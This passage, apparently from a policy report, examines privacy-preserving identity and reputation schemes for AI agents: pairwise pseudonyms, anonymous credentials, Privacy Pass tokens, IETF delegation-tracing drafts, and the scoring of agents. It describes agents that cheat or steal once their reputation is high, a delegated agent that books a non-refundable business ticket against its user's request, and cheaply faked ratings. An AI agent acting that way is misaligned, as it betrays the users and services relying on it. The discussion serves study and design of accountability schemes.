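They compare the identifier to a licence plate, since it means little by itself but lets the registry find the person responsible. The comparison fits poorly in the respect that matters most for privacy, because a plate looks the same to every observer, so a network of cameras can reconstruct a journey. A pairwise identifier is more like a customer number, because each shop has its own number for Ana and can't look her up by another shop's. A designer who followed the licence plate model literally would create an identifier like a7f3 that looks the same to every service.

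The profile could also let services join up records that the identifiers keep separate. Suppose it shows that Ana authorised her agent at 09:14:32 on Monday to spend up to €1,137. If the recruiter and the landlord both read that entry, they can use it to match their records. The registry could avoid this by answering specific questions with only a yes or no, but it would still learn which services had asked about her agent, as KYAPay's issuer does.

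Hadfield and colleagues also want identity schemes to track an agent's "genealogy", meaning which agents were copied or split off from which others. This helps investigators, but if each copy showed services the identifier of the agent it came from, the services could use that identifier to link the copies. The genealogy should therefore stay in the registry.

### Showing part of a credential

A pseudonym says nothing about the person behind it, and the clinic may want to know that she is an adult. An issuer could sign a statement with Ana's name, birth date, city and the fact that she is over 18, but showing the whole statement to prove her age would give away the rest. Selective disclosure credentials deal with this in four steps:

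1. The issuer combines each item with its own random number, called a salt, and hashes the result.
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives Ana's agent the signed list, the items and the salts.
3. The agent sends the clinic the signed list and a single item, "over 18", with its salt.
4. The clinic hashes that item, finds the result in the list and checks the signature. It can't work out the other items by guessing, because it doesn't have their salts.

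The formats chosen for the EU's digital identity wallets work broadly like this.

The weakness is the signature, a long and almost certainly unique number that the agent has to show every time. If the agent also uses the credential on the landlord's website, the clinic and the landlord can match the two visits by the signature, however many items the agent hid. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* draws a similar distinction for China's national system, where selective disclosure limits what a service learns about an agent but doesn't stop it recognising the agent's later calls.

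The usual remedy is for the issuer to sign a batch of, say, 50 copies, each with new salts and a new key, and for the agent to use each copy once. Any reference number that services use to check for revocation must also differ between copies. If Ana runs 200 errands a year, each at one service, four batches are enough, but an agent that contacts 40 landlords in one evening would use most of a batch. The agent could instead keep one copy for each service and reuse it there, in which case the signature would work as a pairwise pseudonym.

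The issuer made all 50 copies and may have kept a list of them, which would let it look up the owner of any signature the clinic sends it. Single-use copies therefore protect Ana from services that compare logs with each other, but not from a service that compares logs with the issuer. Some designers will want to keep this lookup possible so that offenders can be traced.

### Proving it without showing the signature

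Cryptographers have worked for decades on credentials that services can't use to link an agent's records. David Chaum described anonymous credentials in 1985, according to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025). The agent keeps the issuer's signature private and sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that convinces a clinic or landlord that the agent has a valid signature on "over 18" and reveals nothing else. The agent uses fresh random numbers for each proof, so the clinic and the landlord can't match the proofs they receive, and the issuer can't recognise them either.

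This would let a spammer use one credential for a million visits and look like a million people. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a solution for web agents. An "anchor" is a body that vets agents, for instance by checking that the operator is a registered company, and gives each agent a signed endorsement. On its first visit to a site, the agent proves that it has an endorsement from an anchor the site accepts. The proof includes a nullifier, a value that depends on the site's domain name and the current time window. The rest of the proof changes each time, but the nullifier stays the same within that window, so the site can detect a second attempt to use the endorsement. The nullifier behaves like an expiring pairwise pseudonym that the anchor can't trace to an agent.

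The site then gives the agent a different kind of credential for later requests, because general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs take much more computing power and bandwidth.

An agent with an anonymous credential is hidden only among the agents that could have sent the same proof, called its anonymity set. If an anchor vouches only for agents of hospital pharmacists and has 40 members, the clinic knows its visitor is one of 40. These sets shrink as a scheme sorts agents more finely by what the anchor checked. Rescorla and Barnes propose letting an agent prove that one of several equally strict anchors endorsed it, without revealing which.

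*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, requires anchors to be hidden in this way, though this achieves nothing at a site that accepts only one. The design aims to keep Ana's visits unlinkable even if anchors and sites collude. It also covers agents that act for a user. Ana's agent would present her credential, and the clinic couldn't tell from the credential whether she or the agent had sent the request. If the agent misbehaved, the clinic could reduce the access that her credential gives without learning who she is.

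A dishonest issuer can still reduce the anonymity set to one person. It could sign Ana's credentials with a key it uses for nobody else, so any proof verified with that key must be hers. Users therefore need a way to confirm that the issuer uses the same key for everyone.

### Tokens with a quota

Many sites don't need to know anything about Ana and only want to stop one user's agents from swamping them. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, does this with single-use tokens that work like prepaid tickets. Cloudflare explains how an AI company could use it for agents:

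1. The company that runs Ana's agent checks her login and allows her a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour.
2. For each token, the agent's software picks a random number and disguises it, which cryptographers call blinding.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and the signature together are the token.
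5. The agent spends a token with each request. The site checks the signature and makes sure it hasn't seen that number before.

In one version of the disguise, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To get a signature on *m*, the software picks a random *r* and sends the issuer the remainder when *m* × *r*^*e* is divided by *n*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*, and the software divides by *r* to get the signature *m*^*d*.

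With *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the software computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the software halves that to get 14. The clinic checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the clinic only 5 and 14, so they can't match their records without knowing *r*. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

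Suppose Ana's agent spends 3 of its 100 tokens at the clinic, 6 at the recruiter and 40 on the landlord's site, where it compares flats. That leaves 51 for the rest of the hour. The landlord can't tell from the tokens whether the 40 requests he received came from one agent or from forty. A spammer who wants to make 10,000 requests in the same hour needs 100 accounts, so the quota works only if accounts are hard to get in bulk.

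If the clinic wants its own limit of 10 requests per user, these tokens can't enforce it, because the spammer could use all 100 there. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026) addresses this with anonymous rate-limited credentials. An agent can use one credential to make a set number of requests at each site. With a limit of 10, Ana's agent could make 10 requests at the clinic, 10 at the recruiter and 10 at the landlord, but an 11th at the clinic would fail.

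The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) describes anonymous credit tokens, which work more like a prepaid card. The site deducts credits at each visit and issues a new credential with the updated balance hidden inside. If the clinic gives each agent 10 credits and charges 1 for a search and 5 for reserving an appointment, two searches and one reservation leave 3 credits. A second reservation fails, and the clinic learns only that the balance was too low. The agent must finish one request before it starts the next, whereas the rate-limited credentials allow several at once.

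In their basic form, both of these successors require the site to hold the issuer's private key. Cloudflare points out that a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. This would favour the few companies that already handle traffic for much of the web. Versions that any site can check are possible but cost more to run.

It also matters who controls access to tokens. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) credits Apple's Private Access Tokens with keeping a user's visits unlinkable, but objects that they require the hardware maker to have overall control of the device. Mozilla backs an alternative, PACT. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, websites that already know a visitor well issue anonymous tokens that the visitor can show elsewhere. Ana would then depend less on one manufacturer, though someone with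 no established accounts might struggle to get tokens.

### Who learns what

The table covers the case where the three services compare their logs, Ana's agent gives her name only to the landlord, and nothing else in the requests links them to one another.

| What the agent shows | Clinic | Recruiter | Landlord | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global identifier | Ana's name and her other errands | Ana's name and her other errands | Her clinic booking and job enquiry | Can recognise her agent in any log it obtains |
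| Pairwise pseudonyms | The same agent has come back | The same agent has come back | Her name, but no other errand | Can match all three logs if it holds the key |
| Single-use selective disclosure | An adult visited | A qualified pharmacist enquired | Her name and any item the agent showed | Can recognise a copy that a service sends it |
| Zero-knowledge credentials | An adult visited | A qualified pharmacist enquired | Her name and any fact the agent proved | Whom it enrolled, but not where they went |
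| Rate-limited tokens | The request is within quota | The request is within quota | Her name, and that the request is within quota | How many tokens it signed |

Ana's deployer is missing from the table because it sees all her errands whichever method is used. It also runs the software that blinds the tokens and computes the proofs, so the last two methods protect her from an issuer only if the issuer and the deployer are different companies.

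No single type of identifier suits every task. The clinic has to recognise an agent that returns to change a booking it made, so it needs a pairwise pseudonym. A site that lists flats needs only tokens. In November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID proof-of-human credential, proposed four tiers that sites could choose from according to risk. As Biometric Update describes them, a site could require no user identifier, one that lasts for a session, one that lasts across sessions, or a "unique" one that persists everywhere, such as a government ID.

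That top tier requires more than most high-risk actions need. To stop someone from claiming a benefit twice, an office has to know whether they have claimed there before. A nullifier specific to that office can show this while being different from the string the person's agent presents at a clinic.

### How many actions should leave a signed trace

The choice of identifier determines which records someone can join. A designer also has to decide how many records the scheme creates. That number depends on what *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls the accountability surface, the set of actions that the scheme ties to an agent in a verified, stored record.

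Suppose that in one month Ana's agent connects to the clinic four times, makes five requests each time, and exchanges three messages for each request:

| What the agent signs | Records at the clinic | What a record can prove | What the records reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Nothing | Only what is in ordinary logs |
| Each session | 4 | This agent connected that day | When it visited |
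| Each call | 20 | This agent made this booking | Each request and its time |
| Each message | 60 | This agent sent these words | The whole exchange |

If two bookings appear and Ana denies one, session records show only that her agent was connected. Call records can show whether it made the disputed booking, but they also give the clinic a log of everything her agent asked for. The clinic can show that log to others as evidence, and it is harder to dispute than an ordinary log. The Chinese system requires proof with each call only at services that require accountability. Frequent proof also makes revocation faster, because a withdrawn credential stops working at the next call that a service checks.

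More detailed records don't help tell agents apart if they sign with the same key. In the Chinese system, helpers can share their parent's key, and when they do, even a record of every call can't show which of them made the duplicate booking.

For Ana's errands, a sensible rule would be to sign actions that someone might later dispute, such as a booking or an acceptance of terms, and leave browsing unsigned. Pairwise pseudonyms keep any extra detail within one service unless the issuer or the deployer helps match it, whereas under a global identifier every additional record adds to the joined profile.

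### Signed traffic and delegation tracing at the IETF

The IETF's work on signing agents' requests was originally meant to show a site which company had sent a request. Cloudflare, which helped develop the method, warns against extending it to individual users because that would create "an unacceptable privacy risk". The drafts by Rescorla and Barnes and by Schlesinger and colleagues are attempts to give sites control over individual agents without creating that risk. Both date from July 2026, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Rescorla and Barnes say their design hasn't had significant security analysis. They also point out that the nullifier in the related MoLE drafts doesn't appear to include the site's identity, which might prevent an agent from using its endorsement at more than one site.

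A separate group wants to trace work as it passes between agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To get a refund, she has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

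In the draft's solution, each participant keeps its own records and passes along shared identifiers that connect them. One identifier marks the whole job, another points to the previous step, and a list names everyone involved so far. In the draft's sample record, the agent "agent-42" adds an event to a calendar, and the list begins with "user-123".

If Ana asked her agent to organise her move to a new job and a new flat, the recruiter and the landlord could both receive the same job identifier. They could then match their records even if the agent had shown each of them a different pseudonym. Kühlewind and Birkholz recognise this danger and suggest several ways to reduce it:

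- Encrypt the shared identifier so that only an auditor can read it.
- Use a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to connect the records.
- Replace the list of participants with a meaningless code when a request leaves a company, and keep the key to that code inside the company.

With the last of these, the landlord might see only "x81". If he had a complaint, he would send x81 to Ana's deployer, which could look up the rest. This would preserve most of the identifier's value for investigations. But the measures are only suggestions in an early draft, and the draft's sample records show the user's identifier in plain text. A standard would have to make the measures the default, because developers who copy the samples will otherwise create an identifier that services can use to join up their records.

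Kühlewind (2026) records in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that the IETF turned down a first request for a session on this work in July. According to Flanagan, the IETF held one at its San Francisco meeting in November.

### What unlinkable identifiers cost

The main drawback of pairwise pseudonyms is that they make offenders who move between services harder to spot. Suppose a scammer's agent sends 20 fake viewing requests to each of 100 landlords. If the agent had a global identifier, landlords who compared logs would find that it had sent 2,000 requests. With pairwise pseudonyms, each landlord sees 20 requests from an unfamiliar agent, and the identifiers in their logs don't match. The landlords need someone who can combine their complaints, as discussed in the section on stopping abusive agents.

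Anonymous credentials make this harder still. Rescorla and Barnes accept that their design supports neither lists of banned agents nor audits of a particular agent's behaviour. Patterns such as trying stolen passwords across many accounts also become harder to detect. Two operators can get around request limits by lending each other credentials. If each agent may make 10 requests at a site, and one operator needs only the clinic while the other needs only the landlord, each can use the other's allowance and make 20 requests. Privacy Pass tokens can't be cancelled individually after issue, so an agent issued 100 tokens for the hour can still use the other 99 after it is caught misusing the first.

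Keys are another weak point. If Ana's own device holds the key behind her pseudonyms and she loses it, the clinic will no longer recognize her agent, so it may not be able to change her appointment. A backup with her deployer solves that but also lets the deployer compute her pseudonyms. If the issuer uses one key for everyone, a thief who steals it along with the customer list can compute every customer's pseudonyms. For a million customers and a thousand services, that takes a billion hashes, which a modern computer can compute in minutes. The thief could then join any logs that had already leaked. Separate keys for each customer, kept in hardware that doesn't release them, make this theft much harder.

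The designs at the bottom of the table also need more software, more cooperation between companies and more expert review than a keyed hash. Pairwise pseudonyms give much of the benefit for little effort, so they are a reasonable default for personal agents now. A designer can add tokens for browsing as the standards mature.

### What links users whatever the identifier

Even a perfect identifier leaves other ways to match records:

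- **Payment details.** If Ana's agent pays the clinic's booking fee and the landlord's application fee with the same card, the card number links the two. A different virtual card number for each merchant prevents this, though her bank still sees both payments.
- **Network address.** An agent on Ana's home computer shows every site her home's internet address. An agent on a deployer's servers shares its addresses with many other customers, which hides her better.
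- **Timing.** If an agent gets an endorsement at 10:00:00 and someone redeems one at the clinic two seconds later, the anchor and the clinic can guess that they belong together. Collecting endorsements in advance makes the guess less reliable.
- **Content.** An agent that gives every service the same phone number has given them a join key. So has one that tells both the recruiter and the landlord that its user is a pharmacist who must live within ten minutes of a particular clinic. The re-identification experiments described earlier show how little of this an investigator needs.

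A scheme's designer controls little of the other information that services can use to link an agent's records, but a deployer can limit most of it. The deployer can create a separate email address for each service, send only the details a task needs, and vary when the agent sends requests.

The firmest limit on pairwise pseudonyms is that services can still match records by name. The clinic's log contains the entry "patient's name to follow". Once Ana gives the clinic her name, the clinic and the landlord will both have it and can match their records, whatever pseudonyms they hold for her. The recruiter's log stays separate only until she applies for the job. Pairwise pseudonyms therefore protect her best at services that never learn her name, and they become less useful with each service that starts asking for it.

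## Keeping reputation scoring apart from the issuing of identities

Pairwise pseudonyms stop the clinic and the landlord from matching their logs, but they also stop each of them from finding out how an unfamiliar agent has behaved elsewhere. Services will want to know this, and companies already offer reputation scores, which are ratings of an agent's trustworthiness computed from its past behaviour. A scorer needs records of what agents do, and an issuer knows who is behind them, so a company that does both jobs has Ana's identity and a history of her errands.

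Drake's proposed register separates issuing identities from scoring reputation as a design principle. He calls it "a birth certificate office, not a police department". The register proves that an agent exists and, in the upper tiers, that a particular piece of hardware holds its key. Independent bodies monitor the agent, score its behaviour and respond to abuse. Drake thinks an identity provider that also did these things would become a surveillance system.

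In *Security and Privacy Challenges in the Future Forms, Identity Binding, and Authentication*, a developer posting as internet-dot (2026) describes a similar division in a working register of more than 187,000 agents. The register has separate layers for an agent's identifier, its keys and credentials, and its reputation, so an agent can earn a reputation under a pseudonym without every interaction leading back to a person.

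### Who holds what in Drake's draft

The May version of the draft divides the data as follows. "Owner" here means the agent's human operator, if it has one.

| Body | Holds or receives | Does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Registry operator | Identifier, tier, registrar, enrolment time, optional public name, encrypted hardware fingerprint | Owner's email address, private keys, login history, messages |
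| Registrar | All of the above, plus the owner's email address, login credentials and login records | Messages, history of dealings with services |
| Service | A token with the identifier, tier, public name and any extra claims | Hardware fingerprint, in most cases |

The registrar also issues the tokens that agents show to services. It may log them only as needed to enforce rate limits and prevent abuse, and must delete those logs within 24 hours. Drake concludes that the registrar doesn't know what an agent does, whom it talks to or which services it uses.

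The claim about services is too strong. The registrar writes every token, and each token has to name the service it is for so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. The draft suggests that tokens for agents with hardware keys last five minutes or less, so an hour on the landlord's site could take twelve of them. The registrar can therefore see which services the agent uses, as KYAPay's issuer can, though not what the agent asks for there.

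Drake's version is better because of its 24-hour limit. KYAPay's issuer keeps records of Ana's whole week, whereas Drake's registrar would have deleted Monday's visit to the clinic by the end of Tuesday. This protects her if the registrar obeys the rule, which outsiders can't check, and if nobody copies the log each day before the registrar deletes it.

The same version also contradicts its table, because its sample registration message sends the owner's email address to the registry operator, which isn't supposed to have it. Drake's October decision to remove contact details from the register resolves that conflict.

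### How the separation can fail

The principle restricts the issuer but not the scorer. If Ana's agent shows a7f3 everywhere, a scorer that collects reports from the clinic, the recruiter and the landlord can build the profile that the issuer is barred from building. This is part of the design, since Drake intends scorers to accumulate evidence under a permanent identifier.

Even if an issuer does no scoring, others can still use its identifiers to build files on people, as happened with the US Social Security number. The government introduced the numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings, and the agency that issues them doesn't score anyone's credit. Private credit bureaus adopted them because a person's number was the same at every lender, which made it easy to match records into a file on each person.

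A scorer can also learn from the lookups it receives. Drake advises services to consult their own reputation services before consequential decisions. If the clinic looks up a7f3 before confirming an appointment, an outside scorer learns about the appointment even if the clinic never reports anything.

Checking whether a credential is still valid creates a similar leak to the issuer. Under the draft, a service that needs fresh evidence about an agent's hardware can insist on very short-lived tokens, ask the issuer about the token at every request, or make the agent prove again that it has the hardware. In each case, either the agent or the service contacts the issuer during the errand.

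One company, Crypt Inc., runs both the first registrar, 1id.com, and the email and chat services that accept its identities. The email service had 309 accounts in May. A new scheme needs a source of early users, and nothing suggests that the company has misused the data. But according to the draft, a registrar holds no messages, and this registrar's owner also runs a mail server. The draft's accreditation requirements for registrars include yearly audits, technical ability and a financial bond, but no limit on what else the owner may run.

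A scorer could work without a7f3. Suppose the clinic knows Ana's agent as 9c41 and the scorer knows it as 55e0. The clinic encrypts a rating so that only the scorer can read it, and sends it to the issuer marked 9c41. The issuer changes the label to 55e0, removes the clinic's name and forwards the rating to the scorer. The issuer knows that the clinic rated this agent but can't read the rating, and the scorer can read the rating but doesn't know who gave it. The agent can later show the landlord a signed statement that its score is above some threshold, and he can check the signature without contacting the scorer. This arrangement protects Ana's privacy only if the issuer and the scorer don't share what they know.

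Someone judging whether a scheme really separates the two jobs should therefore look for:

- Different owners for the issuer, the scorer and the large services, including any parent company.
- Credentials and scores that a service can verify without contacting the issuer or the scorer at each use.
- Audits that inspect the logs themselves, confirm that deletion happened on time and publish the result.
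- A contractual or legal ban on combining identity data with behaviour records, which still applies if one company buys another.
- A different identifier for the scorer from the ones that services see.

### When cheating and starting again pays

This effort is worthwhile only if scores give services useful information or give agents a reason to behave well. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study that incentive in *Tempting the Agent*, using a model of an agent that handles other people's money and can abandon its name.

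In each period, say a month, the agent handles a volume of business *v*, which grows with its reputation. If it is honest, it earns a fee *f* on each euro. If it cheats, it keeps a share *θ* of that month's volume, pays *κ* to start again, and returns as a newcomer with a small volume *v*₀. The agent discounts future income by a factor *β* per month, so with *β* = 0.9, a euro next month is worth 90 cents today.

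In the simplest case, reputations hardly change from month to month and a newcomer handles too little money to be worth robbing. Staying honest for good is worth *fv*/(1 − *β*), so cheating once pays when

*θv* − *κ* + *βfv*₀/(1 − *β*) > *fv*/(1 − *β*).

The paper's baseline has a fee of 6% and lets a cheat keep 70% of the volume. If the largest possible volume is €10,000 a month, the other baseline values become €500 to start again and €100 a month for a newcomer. With *β* = 0.9:

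| Monthly volume | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | €1,800 | €1,654 |
| €6,000 | €3,600 | €3,754 |

The break-even volume is €4,460, above which an agent does better by stealing than by staying honest. In this example, the agent with the better reputation is therefore the greater risk. A better reputation raises both the income an agent would lose by cheating and the amount it can steal. The amount it can steal grows faster whenever *θ*(1 − *β*) is greater than *f*, and here 0.07 is greater than 0.06. If agents are more patient, with *β* = 0.95, honesty is the better choice at every volume. For the larger agent, it is worth €7,200, compared with €3,814 for cheating.

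These figures probably make reputation look more effective than it is, because this simple case assumes that the newcomer's business never grows. If an agent can win back customers in a few weeks under a new identity, starting again is more attractive.

Gatta and colleagues also examine deposits that an agent forfeits if it cheats. A deposit of 20% of monthly volume would take €1,200 from the larger agent and make honesty the better choice again, as long as tying up the money costs little. They also find that, other things equal, cheating is more tempting if the agent can keep its old name and part of its standing than if it must start from nothing. So permanence, which Drake relies on, deters cheating only if the score also falls far enough after the offence.

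Designers can usefully control how hard it is for a cheat to start again with a clean score. An issuer can make this harder by checking each person once and giving the scorer the same pseudonym for all of that person's agents. A cheat who enrols a new agent then gets the old score back, even though no two services share an identifier for him. Reputation needs an identity that persists at the scorer, but it doesn't have to be global. The protection is limited by the price of renting a stranger's identity. If that is €50, a cheat can start again for about that much.

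The model describes agents that sell services or hold customers' money. Ana's agent is a customer, and the worst it is likely to do to the clinic is miss an appointment, so the case for scoring it is much weaker.

### What happened when anyone could rate an agent

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operator can rate it.

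In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May, along with the linked files, transaction fees and agents' payments. They found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. Most agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

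| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Honest reviewers might not have bothered to attach proof, so the researchers checked the payments made by reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% of these reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents there normally use.

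Faking a good average is cheap. Raising an agent's average from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) ratings of 100, where *n* is the number of ratings it already has. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost under three cents on Base. The median agent needed only one. Destroying a reputation is just as easy because the standard doesn't limit ratings to a scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

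To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers who shared a source. A shared source is evidence of coordination but not proof, since strangers who use the same cryptocurrency exchange can also have one. An innocent explanation is less likely for the largest groups, which moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. There was little money in these markets (the median agent on Base had received $0.70), so the study shows how cheap fraud is rather than how much anyone has lost to it.

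ERC-8004 already follows a version of the separation principle. Its register records identities and ratings, but it warns against trusting a plain average of the ratings and leaves scoring to independent bodies. This separation did not improve the quality of the ratings, which give a scorer little useful information.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction with each rating, using medians instead of averages, and limiting influence per principal instead of per account. Proof of a transaction would make ratings much harder to fake, but on a public ledger it would also let anyone see that a7f3 had paid a fertility clinic. To keep ratings honest and protect privacy, a designer could have each service issue a blinded receipt, similar to the Privacy Pass tokens described earlier. A reviewer could use the receipt for one rating, and it would prove that a transaction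 took place without showing which one.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits losses instead of scoring reputation. A payment goes through only along chains of trust links that have enough unused capacity. A set of trusted participants supplies the first links, and capacity grows when a buyer pays for a service and reports that it went well. Suppose the links from honest participants to a group of cheats have a total capacity of $20. The cheats can create thousands of identities and vouch for one another without limit, but honest participants have at most $20 at risk with them at any one time. The bound held in tests with 10,000 false identities. The design depends on the first participants being honest, and it keeps the trust network on a public ledger, so it suits companies that trade with each other better than it suits Ana.

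### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that better ratings wouldn't help, because agents are the wrong kind of thing to rate. They presented the argument at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Reputation works on people, they say, because a person persists, remembers, behaves somewhat consistently and suffers when others shun them. Language model agents lack all of this:

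- An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory behind an agent's name without anyone noticing.
- The agent's persona is fluid. In one experiment they cite, telling a model to play a particular character made its output up to six times as toxic.
- Its model doesn't change with use, so a penalty teaches it nothing that outlasts its stored notes, which the operator can erase.
- Copies cost almost nothing, so punishing one achieves little.

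An operator can earn a good score with a careful model and then substitute a careless one under the same name. An agent can also complete thousands of small honest deals in a few hours and then cheat on a large one. Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score is systematically misleading, which is worse than imprecise. They would replace reputation with continuous monitoring, automatic intervention, and cryptographic proof of which configuration is running.

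The best reply is that a score can influence the deployer even if it doesn't reform the agent. A restaurant keeps its reputation when the cook leaves, because the owner chooses the next cook and loses money if the food is bad. Ana's deployer likewise chooses the model and the instructions, and can lose customers. Hu and colleagues concede that penalising the operator works for today's commercial services, but they expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer and some agents run without any owner. That is a good reason not to rely on scores for ownerless agents, but it doesn't show that scores are useless for agents with a company behind them.

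The reply doesn't solve the problem of prediction, since a score earned by last month's model may be a poor guide to how this month's will behave. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, address this by tying each assurance to one deployment, meaning a particular model version with particular tools, permissions and controls. The assurance expires after a set period, and a significant change can void it sooner. In their example, a bank's payments agent loses its assurance the day the supplier ships a new model, and the bank has to test the agent again. They also keep this assurance separate from the credential that shows who the agent is and whom it acts for. Hu and colleagues would likewise reset an agent's reputation when its configuration changes, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

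Whether enough evidence can accumulate between version changes is still disputed. For a single personal agent, it can't. In the earlier example, Ana's agent ran 200 errands in a year under eleven software versions, or about 18 errands per version. An agent that makes mistakes on 5% of its errands has a 40% chance of completing 18 without one, and an agent that makes mistakes on 2% has a 70% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. But a deployer with a million customers would have millions of errands for each version. A scorer should therefore rate each version across all the deployer's customers, which gives a far better estimate and requires only totals, with no record of Ana. If Ana herself keeps missing appointments, the clinic can note that under its own pseudonym for her.

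Continuous monitoring could be worse for Ana than a score. Hu and colleagues respond that agents have no privacy interests in the relevant sense, and that monitors would check compliance rather than the content of human interactions. But a monitor that checks whether Ana's agent kept to her rent limit needs access to both the limit and the rent, so this response has the same weakness as Drake's case against pseudonyms.

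### What credit bureaus show about third-party scoring

Several payment and identity companies now sell registers that score agents. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, compares them to credit bureaus, in that a private body computes a score from behaviour that people never agreed to have observed, and they can neither see the model nor appeal. The comparison is apt but a little unfair to today's US bureaus, which have had to obey the Fair Credit Reporting Act since 1971. In its current form the law sets these rules:

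- A bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.
- People can see their files and find out who has asked for them.
- When someone disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and remove anything it can't verify.
- Most negative entries expire after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten.
- A business may obtain a report only for certain purposes. If it turns someone down because of the report, it must tell them and name the bureau.

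Even with these duties, bureaus make many mistakes. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their reports from the three main bureaus with expert help. About 26% found an error that might matter, and 21% got a bureau to change something. The correction changed the score of 13%, and for about 5% the change was large enough that they might have been offered better loan terms. Lenders with verified customers supplied most of that data, so a scorer that takes ratings from unknown agents will probably make more mistakes.

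Matching people to lists of suspects can also go badly wrong. The credit bureau TransUnion sold an add-on that flagged people whose first and last names matched an entry on the US Treasury's sanctions list, without checking other details such as dates of birth. According to the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the resulting lawsuit covered 8,185 people, and TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. A car dealer refused to sell to one of those 1,853, Sergio Ramirez.

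Whether the credit reporting law covers an agent's score depends on whom the score describes and how a business uses it. A score for an airline's customer service agent isn't about a consumer. A score tied to Ana looks much more like the reports the law regulates if a landlord uses it to choose tenants or a recruiter uses it to screen applicants. A shop that uses the same score only to block suspected fraud is a harder case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision about a person if a lender relies heavily on it.

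A designer can write these protections into a scheme without waiting for a court. Expiry conflicts with Drake's draft, in which reputation, good or bad, follows an identity forever. Access and disputes can be compatible with privacy. Ana can prove that a file is hers by signing with the key behind her pseudonym, so she can read and challenge it without giving the scorer her name.

### Designs that combine identity, scores and threat lists

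Experian, one of the three main US credit bureaus, announced Agent Trust on 30 April 2026. *Experian launches Agent Trust for AI-led commerce* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the service links an agent to a verified consumer, issues a token as proof of the link, and keeps a registry that tracks agents' behaviour and other risk signals. *Experian launches Agent Trust to verify humans behind AI shopping* (PPC Land, 2026) explains that Experian links the two because a business receiving an agent's order can't reliably confirm that a real, verified person authorised it.

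That is a good reason for the company to issue the token, but a weaker reason for it to track what the agent does afterwards, especially since it already holds credit files on most American adults. For this company, a ban on combining data would have to cover the credit files as well as the agent registry.

*ERC-8259*, a draft by a developer who posts as ibonon, combines an agent's identity, a score from 0 to 1,000 and a list of threat reports in one system. Ibonon argues that existing blockchain standards let an agent identify itself and act, but give other programs no built-in way to judge it or to warn each other about attacks. Under the draft, a program would look up all three and apply a fixed rule. It would admit agents with a score above 700 and no more than a mild warning, restrict access for those scoring between 300 and 700, and reject those scoring below 300 or reported for an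 attempted exploit.

Responses to the draft exposed two problems. The first is how to score an upgraded model. One reader suggested that every upgraded model should start again from zero. Ibonon agreed that an inherited score is dangerous if an upgrade can change the agent completely, and listed three options without choosing one: never let the model change, let an upgraded model inherit part of the score, or treat a major change as a new identity. The second problem is how to score newcomers. A representative of Agent Health Monitor, which says it has scored about 20,000 agents' accounts, pointed out that a score of 400 means something very different after one observation than after 200. The company therefore publishes a confidence level with each score and separately labels agents it knows too little about. Without such a label, a rule like the one in *ERC-8259* could turn people away only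 because nobody has monitored them yet, and the obvious way for them to gain access would be to accept monitoring.

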